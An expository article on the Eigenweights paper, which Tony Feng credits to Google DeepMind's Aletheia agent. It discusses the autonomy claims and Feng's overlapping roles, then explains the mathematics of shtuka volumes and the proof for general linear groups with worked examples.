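# The Eigenweights Paper: A Mathematical Result Found by Google DeepMind's Aletheia Agent

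## What DeepMind announced in February 2026

*Eigenweights for arithmetic Hirzebruch Proportionality*, by Tony Feng (2026), is a paper in arithmetic geometry, which uses geometric methods to study questions about numbers. It computes the eigenweights, a family of constants in a formula that relates the volumes of certain spaces to derivatives of zeta functions. Feng, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, is the only author, but he credits the theorems and their proofs to Aletheia, a computer system that the AI laboratory Google DeepMind built to do mathematical research.

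On 10 February 2026, the team behind Aletheia presented the Eigenweights paper as a milestone. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) described it as a paper that AI had generated "without any human intervention", although a human wrote the final text, starting from Aletheia's output. They rated the result as publishable in a reputable research journal but did not claim it was a "major advance", a label they reserve for work at the level of the five most prestigious general mathematics journals.

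### The documents and their dates

Every paper discussed here first appeared as a preprint, a manuscript that its authors post online before a journal has accepted it. Mathematicians mostly use arXiv, a free public server that records the date of each version. A new preprint has usually not been through peer review, in which a journal's editor sends the manuscript to other specialists, who check the argument and advise whether to publish it. Feng and colleagues write that peer review in mathematics usually takes over a year, and that only a handful of people anywhere may be able to evaluate a solution to a given research problem.

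The sequence starts on 26 January 2026 with a long paper by Feng and two other mathematicians, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang. *Arithmetic volumes of moduli stacks of Shtukas* (Feng, Yun and Zhang, 2026) proved the volume formula and defined the eigenweights that appear in it. (Shtukas are geometric objects attached to a curve over a finite number system.) Using the formula requires the eigenweights' values, which Feng, Yun and Zhang worked out in a number of simpler cases. For most of the remaining cases, they refer the reader to a separate paper, whose methods they describe as "also devised by AI". They had used AI themselves. In one of their cases, they first found the answer by what they call a "brutal calculation", but then preferred a more elegant proof from Gemini Deep Think, the Google model that Aletheia runs on.

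Feng posted the separate paper, the eigenweights paper, on 30 January, four days later. Feng, Yun and Zhang had already mentioned the sequel in their own paper, so Aletheia almost certainly had the answers before the question became public. The missing eigenweights were therefore not an open problem in the usual sense, one that other mathematicians had known about and failed to solve. Apart from the three of them and anyone who had heard them speak about the work, probably nobody had had a chance to try. The theorems are no less true or new for this, but the problem's age doesn't show how hard it was, whereas the age of a conjecture that had stood for fifty years would.

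In a note under the abstract, Feng credits Aletheia with all of the mathematical content and describes the author's own part, apart from building Aletheia, as rewriting that content as a paper. Feng repeats this in a later "Declaration of AI Usage", links to the raw prompts and outputs, and invites readers to compare them with the finished text.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (the Aletheia report) followed on 10 February, with Feng as the first of 28 authors. The next day, Google published an announcement for the general public, *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*. In it, Luong and Mirrokni (2026) repeated the phrase about human intervention and labelled the eigenweights paper "Reliable autonomous research". They also reported that the results they class as publishable, including this one, had been submitted to reputable journals. The manuscript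 was less than two weeks old at the time.

The announcement's subtitle describes Gemini Deep Think as solving research problems "under direction from expert mathematicians and scientists", which seems to conflict with the bullet point's claim of no human intervention. This is probably because the subtitle covers a whole programme of work, most of it collaborative and some of it in physics and computer science, while the bullet point's claim applies to only one paper. Still, people who read only the subtitle would get a quite different idea of what Google was claiming from those who read only the bullet point.

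DeepMind's team revised the Aletheia report twice, on 12 February and on 6 March. The March version added a summary of results from First Proof, a test for which eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (auxiliary theorems) from their current research. The Stanford mathematician Shurui Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that a majority of the assessors accepted six of Aletheia's answers. The first version of the report already linked to the prompts and outputs behind the eigenweights paper. The March version's abstract still includes the sentence about human intervention.

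### How far the claim goes

The Aletheia report also covers other work, including a paper on independent sets (sets of points in a network, no two of which are neighbours) that two mathematicians wrote with the system's help, and a trial on 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were listed as open. The report's abstract uses the phrase "without any human intervention" only for the eigenweights paper.

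Even for that paper, the phrase is stronger than what Feng and colleagues themselves write further in. They define their highest grade of autonomy as core mathematics that AI generated without any *essential* human intervention, and they add that human authors stay responsible for the final paper. They give the eigenweights paper this grade because people contributed only to the exposition, "aside from posing the original questions". People did intervene, then, if posing the questions and writing up the answer count as intervening, but Feng and colleagues mean that no person supplied a mathematical idea between the question and the proof. This narrower claim is more interesting because readers can test it against the published outputs.

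The authors are more cautious about the importance of the results than about their autonomy. As of February 2026, they knew of no autonomous result close to the standard of the five leading journals. Their "publication grade" category covers nearly everything professional mathematicians publish, from very minor papers to highly influential ones. They warn the public not to conclude from a paper in this category that AI tools have reached the level of human mathematicians.

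The position changed a good deal over the rest of the year. Liu's history of the period classes Aletheia's work as small research results, then lists much larger ones: an OpenAI model's disproof in May of a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that a mathematician at Anthropic found in July with the company's Claude model, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, also with Claude. The eigenweights paper is no longer needed to show that AI can prove new theorems, but it remains useful as an early case with a short, public paper trail that lets readers follow a research question from the prompt to the finished article.

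### A proof in ordinary language

Aletheia is built on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's language model Gemini that uses much more computation on a hard problem before it answers. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a given text, which lets it answer questions, write computer code or attempt a proof. In the summer of 2025, an advanced version of Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known mathematics contest for school students.

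An olympiad problem is guaranteed to have a reasonably short solution that can be found with school-level tools. Research problems have no such guarantee, and they often depend on results scattered through a large technical literature. A model that answers them in one attempt tends to give confident answers it can't support. Luong and Mirrokni give this as the reason for building an agent, here meaning a program that calls a language model repeatedly, lets it use tools, and decides what to do next based on the results. In Aletheia, one component drafts a solution and another looks for flaws in it. A third component repairs the draft if the flaws are small, and the system starts again if they are fatal. Aletheia can search the web to check references. It can also report that it has failed, which saves users from reading many confident wrong answers.

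Aletheia does all of this in natural language, the mixture of English and formulas that mathematicians write. The component that looks for flaws reads a proof roughly as a referee would, and can likewise miss them. Feng and colleagues concede that even with this check, the system is still much more error-prone than people and sometimes misstates what a cited paper proves.

The alternative is a machine-checked proof. A human or an AI writes the definitions, the statement and every step of the argument in a formal language, and a small trusted program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Lean is currently the most widely used system for this. A proof that Lean has accepted contains no errors in reasoning, but its formal statement may not match what people wanted to know. Liu mentions a dispute over such a mismatch in a result on the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI released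 in September 2026 with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines. Proof checkers also don't assess whether a theorem was worth proving.

Aletheia's eigenweights proof is written in ordinary language. In February, Aletheia's developers defended this choice by arguing that formal systems could not yet even state the questions of interest on most research frontiers. That argument looks weaker now that the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis has come out mainly as a Lean file, reportedly of some 17 million lines. Confidence in the eigenweights proof depends on experts reading it and finding no mistake, as with nearly all published mathematics. The first expert to read it was Tony Feng.

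### Tony Feng's three roles

As a mathematician at Berkeley, Feng wrote the paper with Yun and Zhang that defined eigenweights and left most of them to be computed. At DeepMind, Feng was both a project lead and a mathematician on Aletheia. Feng then turned Aletheia's output into the eigenweights paper and vouched for it as complete and correct. Feng is also the first-named author of the report that announced the result and graded its importance.

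The documents disclose this, and nothing about it is improper. But different people would ordinarily do these jobs, and a reader weighing the claim can't rely on their independence here. The Aletheia report states the concern best. Feng and colleagues write that promoters of AI have "obvious incentives to exaggerate" what it can do in mathematics, and that mathematicians have a "somewhat perverse incentive" to overstate AI's part in their own work because doing so brings publicity. Feng belongs to both groups. Someone who understands a problem deeply can also unintentionally steer a system towards the answer through the choice or wording of the question, and only the exact prompts can show whether that happened here.

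The overlap also has advantages. Very few people could have posed this question precisely, and fewer still could have judged whether three unfamiliar proofs in the subject worked. An outsider at DeepMind would have been more independent but much easier to fool. Feng also has a reason unrelated to AI to want the values right, since the volume formula with Yun and Zhang is of little practical use without them. In the simplest cases, the new formulas reproduce values that Feng, Yun and Zhang had already obtained by other methods, which is a partial check on Feng's reading.

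These concerns matter more for some questions than for others. Anyone with the training can check the paper's proof line by line without trusting Feng. It is harder to establish who did what, because the evidence is partly Feng's own account and partly the prompts and outputs that DeepMind published. The quality of the result is a matter of judgement, and on that the opinions of mathematicians with no stake in Aletheia count most.

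## The question the paper answers: volumes of spaces of shtukas

Eigenweights come from a line of work that began in 1958, when the mathematician Friedrich Hirzebruch found that the volumes of certain complicated spaces are in a fixed ratio to the volumes of much simpler ones.

### Hirzebruch's proportionality principle

The easiest case to picture is a closed surface with g holes, where g is at least 2. Such a surface can carry a geometry with constant negative curvature, while a sphere has constant positive curvature. The total curvature of a closed surface is 2π times its Euler characteristic, a whole number that is 2 − 2g for the surface with g holes and 2 for the sphere. The total curvature of the surface with g holes is therefore (1 − g) times that of the sphere.

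In higher dimensions, geometers can combine curvature terms in several ways before adding them up, and each way gives a total called a Chern number. In two complex dimensions there are two Chern numbers. For the projective plane, which takes the place of the sphere, they are 9 and 3. For the closed, negatively curved spaces Hirzebruch studied, the two numbers are always in the same ratio, 9 to 3. *On ratios of Chern numbers for complex hyperbolic branched covers* (2025) gives the theorem that, for complex hyperbolic spaces of any dimension, a single constant converts every Chern number of projective space into the matching Chern number of the curved space. *The cohomology of the moduli space of abelian varieties* (2011) points out, for a related space, that once the proportionality is known, finding one top-dimensional value gives all the others.

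The constant often comes from number theory. The Riemann zeta function is the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ⋯, and ζ(2) = π²/6. One example starts with the upper half of the plane, with its hyperbolic geometry, and treats two points as the same if a two-by-two matrix of whole numbers with determinant 1 carries one to the other. The resulting surface has area π/3, which is 2/π times ζ(2). It has an infinitely long, thin end, so it isn't closed, but in 1977 David Mumford extended Hirzebruch's principle to spaces of this kind. Feng, Yun and Zhang explain that, in general, the constant is essentially a product of special values of zeta functions or of their relatives, the L-functions.

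### Counting bundles on a curve

Feng, Yun and Zhang work with a curve over a finite field in place of the whole numbers. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Mathematicians write q for the number of elements. The smallest has q = 2, with elements 0 and 1 and the rule 1 + 1 = 0. The simplest curve is the projective line, which consists of all values of one coordinate plus a point at infinity. Over the field with two elements, it has three points: 0, 1 and ∞. It also has points whose coordinates lie in larger finite fields, and the degree of a point measures how large that field must be.

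The zeta function of a curve is a sum like Riemann's, but over finite collections of points (repeats allowed) instead of whole numbers. A collection of total degree d contributes q^(−ds). On the projective line with q = 2, there is one empty collection, and there are 3 collections of degree 1, 7 of degree 2 and 15 of degree 3. Hence

ζ(2) = 1 + 3/4 + 7/16 + 15/64 + ⋯ = 8/3.

For any q, the zeta function of the projective line is 1/((1 − q^(−s))(1 − q^(1−s))). From here on, ζ means the zeta function of the curve.

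A vector bundle attaches a space of vectors to every point of the curve. Two bundles can look the same near each point and still have different overall twists, as a Möbius strip differs from a plain band. For a group G of matrices, a G-bundle is a bundle whose pieces are glued together using only matrices from G. For SL₂, the two-by-two matrices with determinant 1, this means a bundle of two-dimensional spaces whose total twist cancels out. There are infinitely many such bundles, so mathematicians weight each one by 1 divided by its number of symmetries, which makes the total finite.

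The projective line with q = 2 is small enough to do by hand. There is one SL₂-bundle for each n = 0, 1, 2, …, made of one line bundle twisted n times in one direction and another twisted n times in the opposite direction. For n = 0 the symmetries are the 6 matrices of SL₂ with entries 0 and 1. For n ≥ 1 there are 2^(2n+1) symmetries, so 8, 32, 128 and so on. The weighted count is

1/6 + 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/128 + ⋯ = 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3,

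and q^(−3) · ζ(2) = 1/8 · 8/3 is also 1/3. For other values of q, both sides equal 1/((q² − 1)(q − 1)). The exponent −3 is the dimension of the space of bundles, a number that can be negative because symmetries count against it.

Dennis Gaitsgory and Jacob Lurie proved a much more general statement, which holds for any curve and includes further zeta values for other groups. Feng, Yun and Zhang recover this theorem as the case of their formula that involves no derivatives.

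### What a shtuka is

The Frobenius map raises coordinates to the q-th power. It fixes the elements of the field with q elements and changes all others. Applying it to a bundle over a larger field gives another bundle, called the Frobenius twist. If the two bundles are isomorphic, meaning the same up to a change of coordinates, the original comes from the field with q elements and so appears in the weighted count above.

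Shtukas relax that condition. (Vladimir Drinfeld introduced them in the 1970s, and the word is Russian for "thing".) A shtuka is a chain of bundles, starting with any bundle and altering it r times, each time at a point of the curve, together with an isomorphism between the last bundle and the Frobenius twist of the first. The r points are called legs. With no legs, the definition gives back the bundles over the small field.

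A coweight specifies the kind of alteration that happens at a leg. For GLₙ, the group of invertible n-by-n matrices, the simplest are the minuscule coweights (1, …, 1, 0, …, 0), with m ones. Here the alteration lets functions with values in the bundle have a simple pole, a mild kind of infinity, at the leg in m of the n available directions. The possible choices of these m directions form a space called a flag variety, written G/P. Its dimension is m(n − m), and for n = 2 and m = 1 it is a projective line.

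For GLₙ, a list of coweights is possible only if the legs' changes to the bundle's total twist cancel, because Frobenius leaves the total twist unchanged. An alteration with m ones raises it by m, so other legs must lower it by the same total amount. When the changes cancel, each leg adds one dimension for its position on the curve and m(n − m) for the choice of directions.

### Defining a volume for a space that isn't compact

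Once there are legs, the space of shtukas has positive dimension, so its size has to be a volume rather than a count. Algebraic geometers usually get a volume by multiplying a natural class of the space by itself until it reaches top degree, then integrating. That fails here because the space is almost never compact, and its top-degree cohomology, where the product would lie, is zero as soon as a leg makes a nontrivial alteration, as Wang and Wei (2026) observe in *Arithmetic volume of Shtukas and Langlands duality*. (Cohomology is a sequence of vector spaces that records the shape of a space.)

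Feng, Yun and Zhang therefore move the calculation to the space of all G-bundles. Each leg gives an operator on the cohomology of that space. The operator takes a class, pulls it back to the space that records bundles before and after the alteration, multiplies it by a chosen class η, and integrates over all possible alterations. They compose the r operators with Frobenius and define the arithmetic volume as the trace of the result, which is the sum of the diagonal entries of its matrix, with a minus sign in odd degrees. If the spaces were compact, the Lefschetz trace formula would make this trace equal to the integral.

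Wang and Wei call the definition "ad hoc", which seems fair, since it would be hard to guess from the space of shtukas alone. When there are no legs, it correctly gives the volume as the weighted number of bundles. The matrix is infinite, so the sum might not have converged, but Feng, Yun and Zhang prove that it always does, because the entries from the legs grow only polynomially while those from Frobenius shrink exponentially.

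### Why r legs give r-th derivatives

SL₂ has no minuscule coweight except zero, so the smallest example with legs uses PGL₂, in which two matrices count as equal if one is a multiple of the other. The space of PGL₂-bundles on the projective line has two components, and the cohomology of each consists of polynomials in two generators, a and b. After a standard switch to the inverse of Frobenius, which factors out q^(−3), Frobenius multiplies a by 1/q² and b by 1/q. For q = 2, the products with one factor (a and b) contribute 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 to the trace, and the products with two factors (a², ab and b²) contribute 1/16 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 7/16. These sums are again terms of the series for ζ(2).

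Now add a leg. Its operator obeys the product rule of calculus, up to terms that don't affect the trace, and it multiplies each generator by the same number ε. A product with N factors therefore picks up εN. With r legs it picks up (εN)^r, and the series becomes

ε^r · (1^r · 3/4 + 2^r · 7/16 + 3^r · 15/64 + ⋯).

Differentiation has the same effect on the zeta function. In ζ(s + 2), the term for N contains q^(−Ns), so each derivative with respect to s multiplies the term by −N log q. So r legs produce the r-th derivative, apart from powers of log q and the eigenweight ε.

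### The Feng–Yun–Zhang formula

Larger groups have several zeta factors, and a leg can act on each of them with a different strength. Suppose that G is semisimple, a condition that PGLₙ and most of the other groups here satisfy, and that all r legs have the same minuscule coweight and the same class η. The theorem of Feng, Yun and Zhang is then

vol(Sht, η) = #π₁(G) · q^(dim Bun) · D^r L(s₁, …, sₙ), evaluated at s₁ = ⋯ = sₙ = 0,

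where

L(s₁, …, sₙ) = ζ(s₁ + d₁) · ζ(s₂ + d₂) ⋯ ζ(sₙ + dₙ)

and

D = −(1/log q) · (ε₁ ∂/∂s₁ + ε₂ ∂/∂s₂ + ⋯ + εₙ ∂/∂sₙ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Sht is the space of shtukas, and η is the class that each leg contributes.
- #π₁(G) is the number of components of the space of G-bundles, which is 2 for PGL₂.
- dim Bun is the dimension of that space. It equals (g − 1) times the dimension of G, where g is the genus of the curve (0 for the projective line).
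- n is the rank of G, the number of independent coordinates on its diagonal matrices.
- d₁, …, dₙ are whole numbers that depend only on G. For PGL₂ the only one is 2, and for PGL₃ they are 2 and 3.
- ∂/∂sᵢ means differentiating with respect to sᵢ while holding the other variables fixed.
- ε₁, …, εₙ are the eigenweights.

With two legs on PGL₃, applying D twice gives 1/(log q)² times

ε₁² ζ″(2)ζ(3) + 2ε₁ε₂ ζ′(2)ζ′(3) + ε₂² ζ(2)ζ″(3).

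If ε₁ = ε₂, the eigenweights factor out, leaving an ordinary second derivative of the product. If they differ, each term has its own coefficient, so computing the volume requires knowing the eigenweights. Feng, Yun and Zhang also write the product as ζ(ε₁s + d₁) ⋯ ζ(εₙs + dₙ) with a single variable s, so the eigenweights are the relative rates at which the arguments of the factors change with s.

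Legs of different types each have their own operator D, and the formula then requires the underlying operators to commute, so that their order doesn't matter. They always do for simple groups, except possibly those of type D with even rank, which make up half of the even orthogonal family. For GLₙ, which is not semisimple, the product includes a factor ζ(s + 1) that is infinite at s = 0, so Feng, Yun and Zhang adjust the formula to remove the infinity.

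They also prove a version without derivatives, which is closer to Hirzebruch's theorem. If η fixes each leg at a point of the curve, the volume is the weighted count of bundles multiplied by an integral over one flag variety for each leg. The flag varieties take the place of projective space, and the zeta values give the constant. Derivatives and eigenweights appear only when the legs can move.

### How to compute an eigenweight

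Eigenweights depend on the group, the coweight and η, but not on the curve or on q, so they have a purely algebraic definition. For GLₙ, this definition involves only symmetric polynomials in x₁, …, xₙ, which stay the same when any of the variables are swapped. The power sum pₖ is x₁^k + ⋯ + xₙ^k, and every symmetric polynomial is a combination of p₁, …, pₙ and their products.

There is one choice still to make, the class η. Feng uses only the one most natural for volumes, which for the coweight with m ones is (x₁ + ⋯ + xₘ) raised to the power m(n − m) + 1. The eigenweight εₖ then comes from four steps:

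1. Differentiate pₖ along the coweight, which means adding its derivatives with respect to x₁, …, xₘ.
2. Multiply the result by η.
3. Integrate over the flag variety G/P. In practice, divide by the product of all differences xⱼ − xᵢ, with i among the first m indices and j among the rest. Then add up the versions of this fraction for every way of choosing m of the n variables. The denominators cancel, and the answer is a symmetric polynomial.
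4. Discard every product of lower power sums. What remains is a number times pₖ, and that number is εₖ.

The degree of the polynomial falls by 1 in the first step, rises by m(n − m) + 1 in the second and falls by m(n − m) in the third, so it is unchanged overall. When an operator multiplies something by a constant, that constant is called an eigenvalue, hence the name "eigenweights".

GL₂ with the coweight (1, 0) shows the recipe at work. For p₂ = x₁² + x₂², differentiating with respect to x₁ gives 2x₁. Here η is x₁², so the second step gives 2x₁³. The flag variety is a projective line, and integration turns this into

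2x₁³/(x₂ − x₁) + 2x₂³/(x₁ − x₂) = −2(x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂²) = −p₂ − p₁².

The term p₁² is a product, so it drops out, leaving −p₂ and an eigenweight of −1. The same steps applied to p₁ also give −1. The sign depends on conventions, and Wang and Wei choose theirs so that eigenweights should be positive.

PGL₂ has this eigenweight too, which is enough to finish the earlier example. For two legs on the projective line with q = 2, the volume is

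2 · 1/8 · (−1)² · (1 · 3/4 + 4 · 7/16 + 9 · 15/64 + ⋯) = 1/4 · 304/27 = 76/27,

or about 2.8.

Feng, Yun and Zhang prove that altering a bundle at a point changes its characteristic classes (the cohomology classes that measure its twisting) by a version of Taylor's formula. Its leading term is the derivative along the coweight, which is why the recipe starts with this derivative. The last step can drop products because the operator obeys the product rule, so its effect on the power sums determines its effect on their products.

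### Why mathematicians want these volumes

The surface of area π/3 is the simplest example of a Shimura variety. Shimura varieties link geometry to number theory, and many classify abelian varieties, the higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. Hirzebruch's principle, with Mumford's extension, gives their ordinary volumes. Wedhorn and Ziegler's *Tautological rings of Shimura varieties and cycle classes of Ekedahl-Oort strata* (2018) gives a purely algebraic proof of the principle for a large class of Shimura varieties.

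Number theorists also want a finer invariant, the arithmetic volume. Many Shimura varieties have equations with whole-number coefficients, which one can reduce modulo each prime, and the arithmetic volume includes contributions from all the primes. Where mathematicians have computed it, the result involves a first derivative. For example, the formulas in *A Hirzebruch proportionality principle in Arakelov geometry* contain ratios of ζ′ to ζ at negative odd numbers, where ζ is now the Riemann zeta function. But the arithmetic volume is known only for specific families. Among unitary groups, for instance, Feng, Yun and Zhang cite results only for signature (1, n − 1), which corresponds to a coweight with a single 1.

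Shtukas are the counterpart of Shimura varieties over finite fields, and mathematicians can prove more about them. Derivatives of every order occur, and the eigenweights have a geometric meaning, whereas Wang and Wei call their meaning for ordinary numbers "somewhat mysterious". The hope is to use the finite-field formulas to predict the arithmetic volumes of Shimura varieties. Feng writes that the approach uniformly explains the constants in the known results, but leaves the details to future work with Yun and Zhang.

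Feng, Yun and Zhang's original motivation was narrower. They had earlier related higher derivatives of an Eisenstein series, a function built by summing over a lattice, to intersection numbers on spaces of shtukas. Their theorem covered only the "non-singular" coefficients of the series, and for the constant term they needed an arithmetic volume. That application uses unitary groups and the simplest alteration, where the eigenweights are all equal and the three could complete the calculation themselves, so it didn't depend on the eigenweights they left open. Those eigenweights matter more for the comparison with Shimura varieties. The spin coweight of the symplectic groups, one of the open cases, corresponds to the space that classifies abelian varieties, and the coweights of GLₙ with more ones correspond to unitary groups of other signatures.

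### Which eigenweights were missing

Feng, Yun and Zhang found the eigenweights of GLₙ for m = 1, where they are all equal, and for m = 2, where they already have a much more complicated formula. They also settled the standard coweight of the special orthogonal groups, the groups of rotations. They left open the coweights of GLₙ with three or more ones, the spin coweights of the symplectic and even orthogonal groups, and the question of whether the operators for different coweights always commute. (Wang and Wei later extended the volume formula itself to coweights that are not minuscule.)

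For any one group and coweight, the four-step recipe in principle gives the answer after a finite calculation, but the calculation grows quickly. For GL₂₀ and ten ones, η is a 101st power, and the integral is a sum of 184,756 fractions with 100 factors in each denominator. Feng, Yun and Zhang lacked a single formula valid for all n and m. A computer can easily test a proposed formula by running the recipe for small n and comparing the results, but a proof has to cover every case.

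## The proof for general linear groups, step by step

Aletheia's proof for GLₙ follows the four-step recipe and carries it out for every n and m at once. The first two steps are easy. Take the coweight with m ones, let N = m(n − m) + 1, and let A stand for the first m variables x₁, …, xₘ. Write pₖ(A) for the k-th power sum of those variables alone. Differentiating pₖ along the coweight gives k · pₖ₋₁(A), and η is p₁(A)^N, so the polynomial to integrate is

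k · p₁(A)^N · pₖ₋₁(A).

The main task is to integrate this polynomial and find how many copies of pₖ are left after discarding products. The proof does this with four standard tools. The simplest coweight needs only one, so it is the first example.

### Localization: from an integral to a finite sum

Atiyah–Bott localization turns an integral over a space with many symmetries into a finite sum, here the sum of fractions in the recipe's third step. For GLₙ, the space G/P is a Grassmannian, whose points are the m-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space. A diagonal matrix stretches each coordinate axis by its own factor, which moves most subspaces. The only subspaces that every diagonal matrix leaves in place are those that contain m of the n axes. The sum has one term for each of these subspaces.

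The denominator of each term has one factor for each independent direction in which the fixed subspace can move. For example, take the plane through axes 1 and 2 in four-dimensional space. One can tilt axis 1 towards axis 3 or axis 4, and do the same with axis 2. These four movements give the denominator

(x₃ − x₁)(x₄ − x₁)(x₃ − x₂)(x₄ − x₂).

The other terms come from the other pairs of axes, so there are six terms in all.

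Feng, Yun and Zhang had already proved a version of this formula for all the groups they consider. To fix its overall scale, they use a test integrand whose integral they already know. On the Grassmannian of planes, the same test would be to integrate the denominator. Every term is then 1, and the sum is 6, the Euler characteristic of that Grassmannian.

Nothing in the fractions themselves shows which polynomial they will add up to.

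### First example: projective space

With a single 1 in the coweight, the subspaces are lines through the origin, and together they make up projective space. There are n fixed lines. Now N = n and A contains only x₁, so the integrand is k · x₁^(n+k−1). Localization turns it into

(−1)^(n−1) · k · ∑ᵢ xᵢ^(n+k−1) / ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (xᵢ − xⱼ).

The sign comes from reversing the n − 1 differences in each denominator. The sum equals hₖ, the complete symmetric polynomial, which adds up all products of k variables with repeats allowed. For example, if n = 3, k = 1 and the variables are 1, 2 and 3, the three fractions are 1/2, −8 and 27/2, and they add up to 6, which is 1 + 2 + 3. The general identity follows from Lagrange's formula for the polynomial that passes through a given set of points.

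The last step is to discard products. An identity of Newton's says that

k · hₖ = pₖ + h₁pₖ₋₁ + h₂pₖ₋₂ + ⋯ + hₖ₋₁p₁.

Every term on the right except pₖ is a product, so the integral leaves (−1)^(n−1) pₖ. The eigenweight is therefore (−1)^(n−1) for every k. For n = 2 this gives −1, as found earlier for GL₂.

Feng, Yun and Zhang get the same values using the elementary symmetric polynomials eₖ, the sums of all products of k different variables. The operator multiplies each eₖ by exactly (−1)^(n−1), so their version has nothing to discard.

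### Schur polynomials: integration as cutting off a rectangle

With two or more ones, the integrand involves several variables, and Lagrange's formula no longer gives the answer in one step. The proof therefore rewrites the integrand in terms of polynomials that are easy to integrate.

These are the Schur polynomials. There is one for each partition, which is a way of writing a whole number as a list of parts in decreasing order. For instance, (4, 2) is a partition of 6. Its Young diagram has 4 boxes in the first row and 2 in the second, lined up on the left. The Schur polynomial s(4, 2) is a sum over all the ways to put the index of a variable in each box so that the indices never decrease along a row and always increase down a column. Each filling contributes the product of its variables. In two variables, s(2, 1) is x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂². A single row of k boxes gives hₖ, and a single column of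 k boxes gives eₖ. With m variables, a diagram of more than m rows has no valid filling, so its Schur polynomial is zero.

The central lemma describes what integration does to a Schur polynomial in the variables of A. Let Π be the rectangle with m rows and n − m columns.

- If the diagram contains Π, remove n − m boxes from each row. The integral is (−1)^(m(n−m)) times the Schur polynomial of the remaining diagram, now in all n variables.
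- If the diagram does not contain Π, the integral is zero.

The proof uses Cauchy's formula, which expresses a Schur polynomial as a quotient. The denominator is the product of the differences between each pair of variables. The numerator is the sum of all versions of one monomial obtained by permuting the variables, with a minus sign for odd permutations. For s(a, b) in x₁ and x₂, that monomial has exponents a + 1 and b.

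The next step is to integrate over the planes in four-dimensional space. The six fractions from localization can be written with the product of all differences of the four variables as a common denominator. Their numerators then combine into one alternating sum with exponents a + 1, b, 1 and 0. If two exponents are equal, the terms cancel in pairs and the sum is zero. This happens when b is 0 or 1, so that the second row is too short to contain the two-by-two square. Otherwise, the quotient is s(a − 2, b − 2) by Cauchy's formula.

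Feng notes that the lemma resembles results in the literature but reports finding no exact reference for it. The geometry enters at this step, and the rest of the argument is about polynomials and diagrams.

### Frobenius's identity: from power sums to Schur polynomials

The integrand is a product of power sums, so the proof first has to rewrite it in terms of Schur polynomials. It uses Georg Frobenius's identity, in which the coefficients are characters of symmetric groups.

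The symmetric group on M objects consists of all their permutations. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that doing one permutation after another corresponds to multiplying the matrices. It is irreducible if it has no smaller representation inside it. The character of a representation gives the trace of each matrix, which depends only on the permutation's cycle type. The cycle type is the list of cycle lengths, which is a partition of M. Duncan (2023) explains in *Symmetric Groups and General Linear Groups* that the irreducible representations also correspond to the partitions of M. Let χ(λ; ν) be the character of the representation for λ at a permutation of cycle type ν.

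Frobenius's identity is

p_ν = ∑ χ(λ; ν) · s(λ),

where p_ν is the product of the power sums whose indices are the parts of ν, and the sum runs over all partitions λ of the same number. For the integrand above, ν has one part equal to k − 1 and N parts equal to 1. It is the cycle type of a permutation that moves k − 1 objects round in one cycle and leaves N objects where they are.

In two variables, for example,

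(x₁ + x₂)⁶ = s(6) + 5 s(5, 1) + 9 s(4, 2) + 5 s(3, 3).

As a check, setting both variables to 1 gives 64 on the left side and 7 + 25 + 27 + 5 = 64 on the right.

After integration, the answer is a combination of Schur polynomials s(π) for partitions π of k, and the recipe uses the coefficient of pₖ in each. To find it, the proof uses Frobenius's identity a second time, in reverse, writing s(π) in terms of products of power sums. The only term with a single power sum is pₖ, and its coefficient is χ(π; k)/k, where the k in χ(π; k) stands for the cycle type of a single cycle of length k. The k in the denominator cancels the k from differentiation.

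### The Murnaghan–Nakayama rule: from diagrams to numbers

The remaining task is to find the values of the characters. The Murnaghan–Nakayama rule computes each value, a whole number, from a diagram and a cycle type.

To compute the character, we take the cycle lengths in a fixed order and remove one border strip of each length from the diagram until no boxes are left. A border strip of length L is a connected run of L boxes along the lower right edge of the diagram that contains no two-by-two square and whose removal leaves a valid diagram. Each strip has a plus sign if it occupies an odd number of rows and a minus sign if it occupies an even number. We multiply the signs of the strips in each possible sequence of removals, then add these products to get the character. If a sequence reaches a diagram with no strip of the required length, it contributes zero.

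A cycle of length 1 removes a single box and always gives a plus sign. Once only these cycles are left, the rule counts the ways to take the diagram apart box by box, and this count equals the dimension of the representation. For a two-row diagram with M boxes, b of them in the second row, the dimension is C(M, b) − C(M, b − 1), where C(M, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from M. For diagrams with more rows, the hook length formula gives the dimension as M! divided by a product of one whole number for each box.

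Feng illustrates the rule with the staircase (4, 3, 2, 1) and a permutation that has one cycle of length 3 and seven fixed objects. There are three ways to remove a strip of three boxes. Each strip crosses two rows, so each has a minus sign. The remaining diagrams have dimensions 14, 20 and 14, so the character is −(14 + 20 + 14) = −48.

For a single cycle of length k, the whole diagram has to be one strip, which is possible only if it is a hook, meaning one row and one column that share a corner. A hook with j boxes below its first row gives (−1)^j, and every other diagram gives zero, so most of the Schur polynomials in the integral contribute nothing to the eigenweight. The factors (−1)^j produce the alternating signs in the final formula.

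### Second example: planes in four-dimensional space

For GL₄ and the coweight (1, 1, 0, 0), we have m = 2 and N = 5, the rectangle Π is a two-by-two square, and the overall sign is plus.

For k = 2, the integrand is 2(x₁ + x₂)⁶, whose expansion appears above. Integration removes s(6) and s(5, 1), because neither diagram contains the square. It turns s(4, 2) into s(2), which is h₂, and s(3, 3) into s(1, 1), which is e₂. The integral is therefore

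2(9h₂ + 5e₂) = 9(p₁² + p₂) + 5(p₁² − p₂) = 4p₂ + 14p₁².

Discarding the product p₁² leaves 9 − 5 = 4 as the eigenweight. Here 9 = 15 − 6 is the dimension for the diagram (4, 2), and 5 = 20 − 15 is the dimension for (3, 3).

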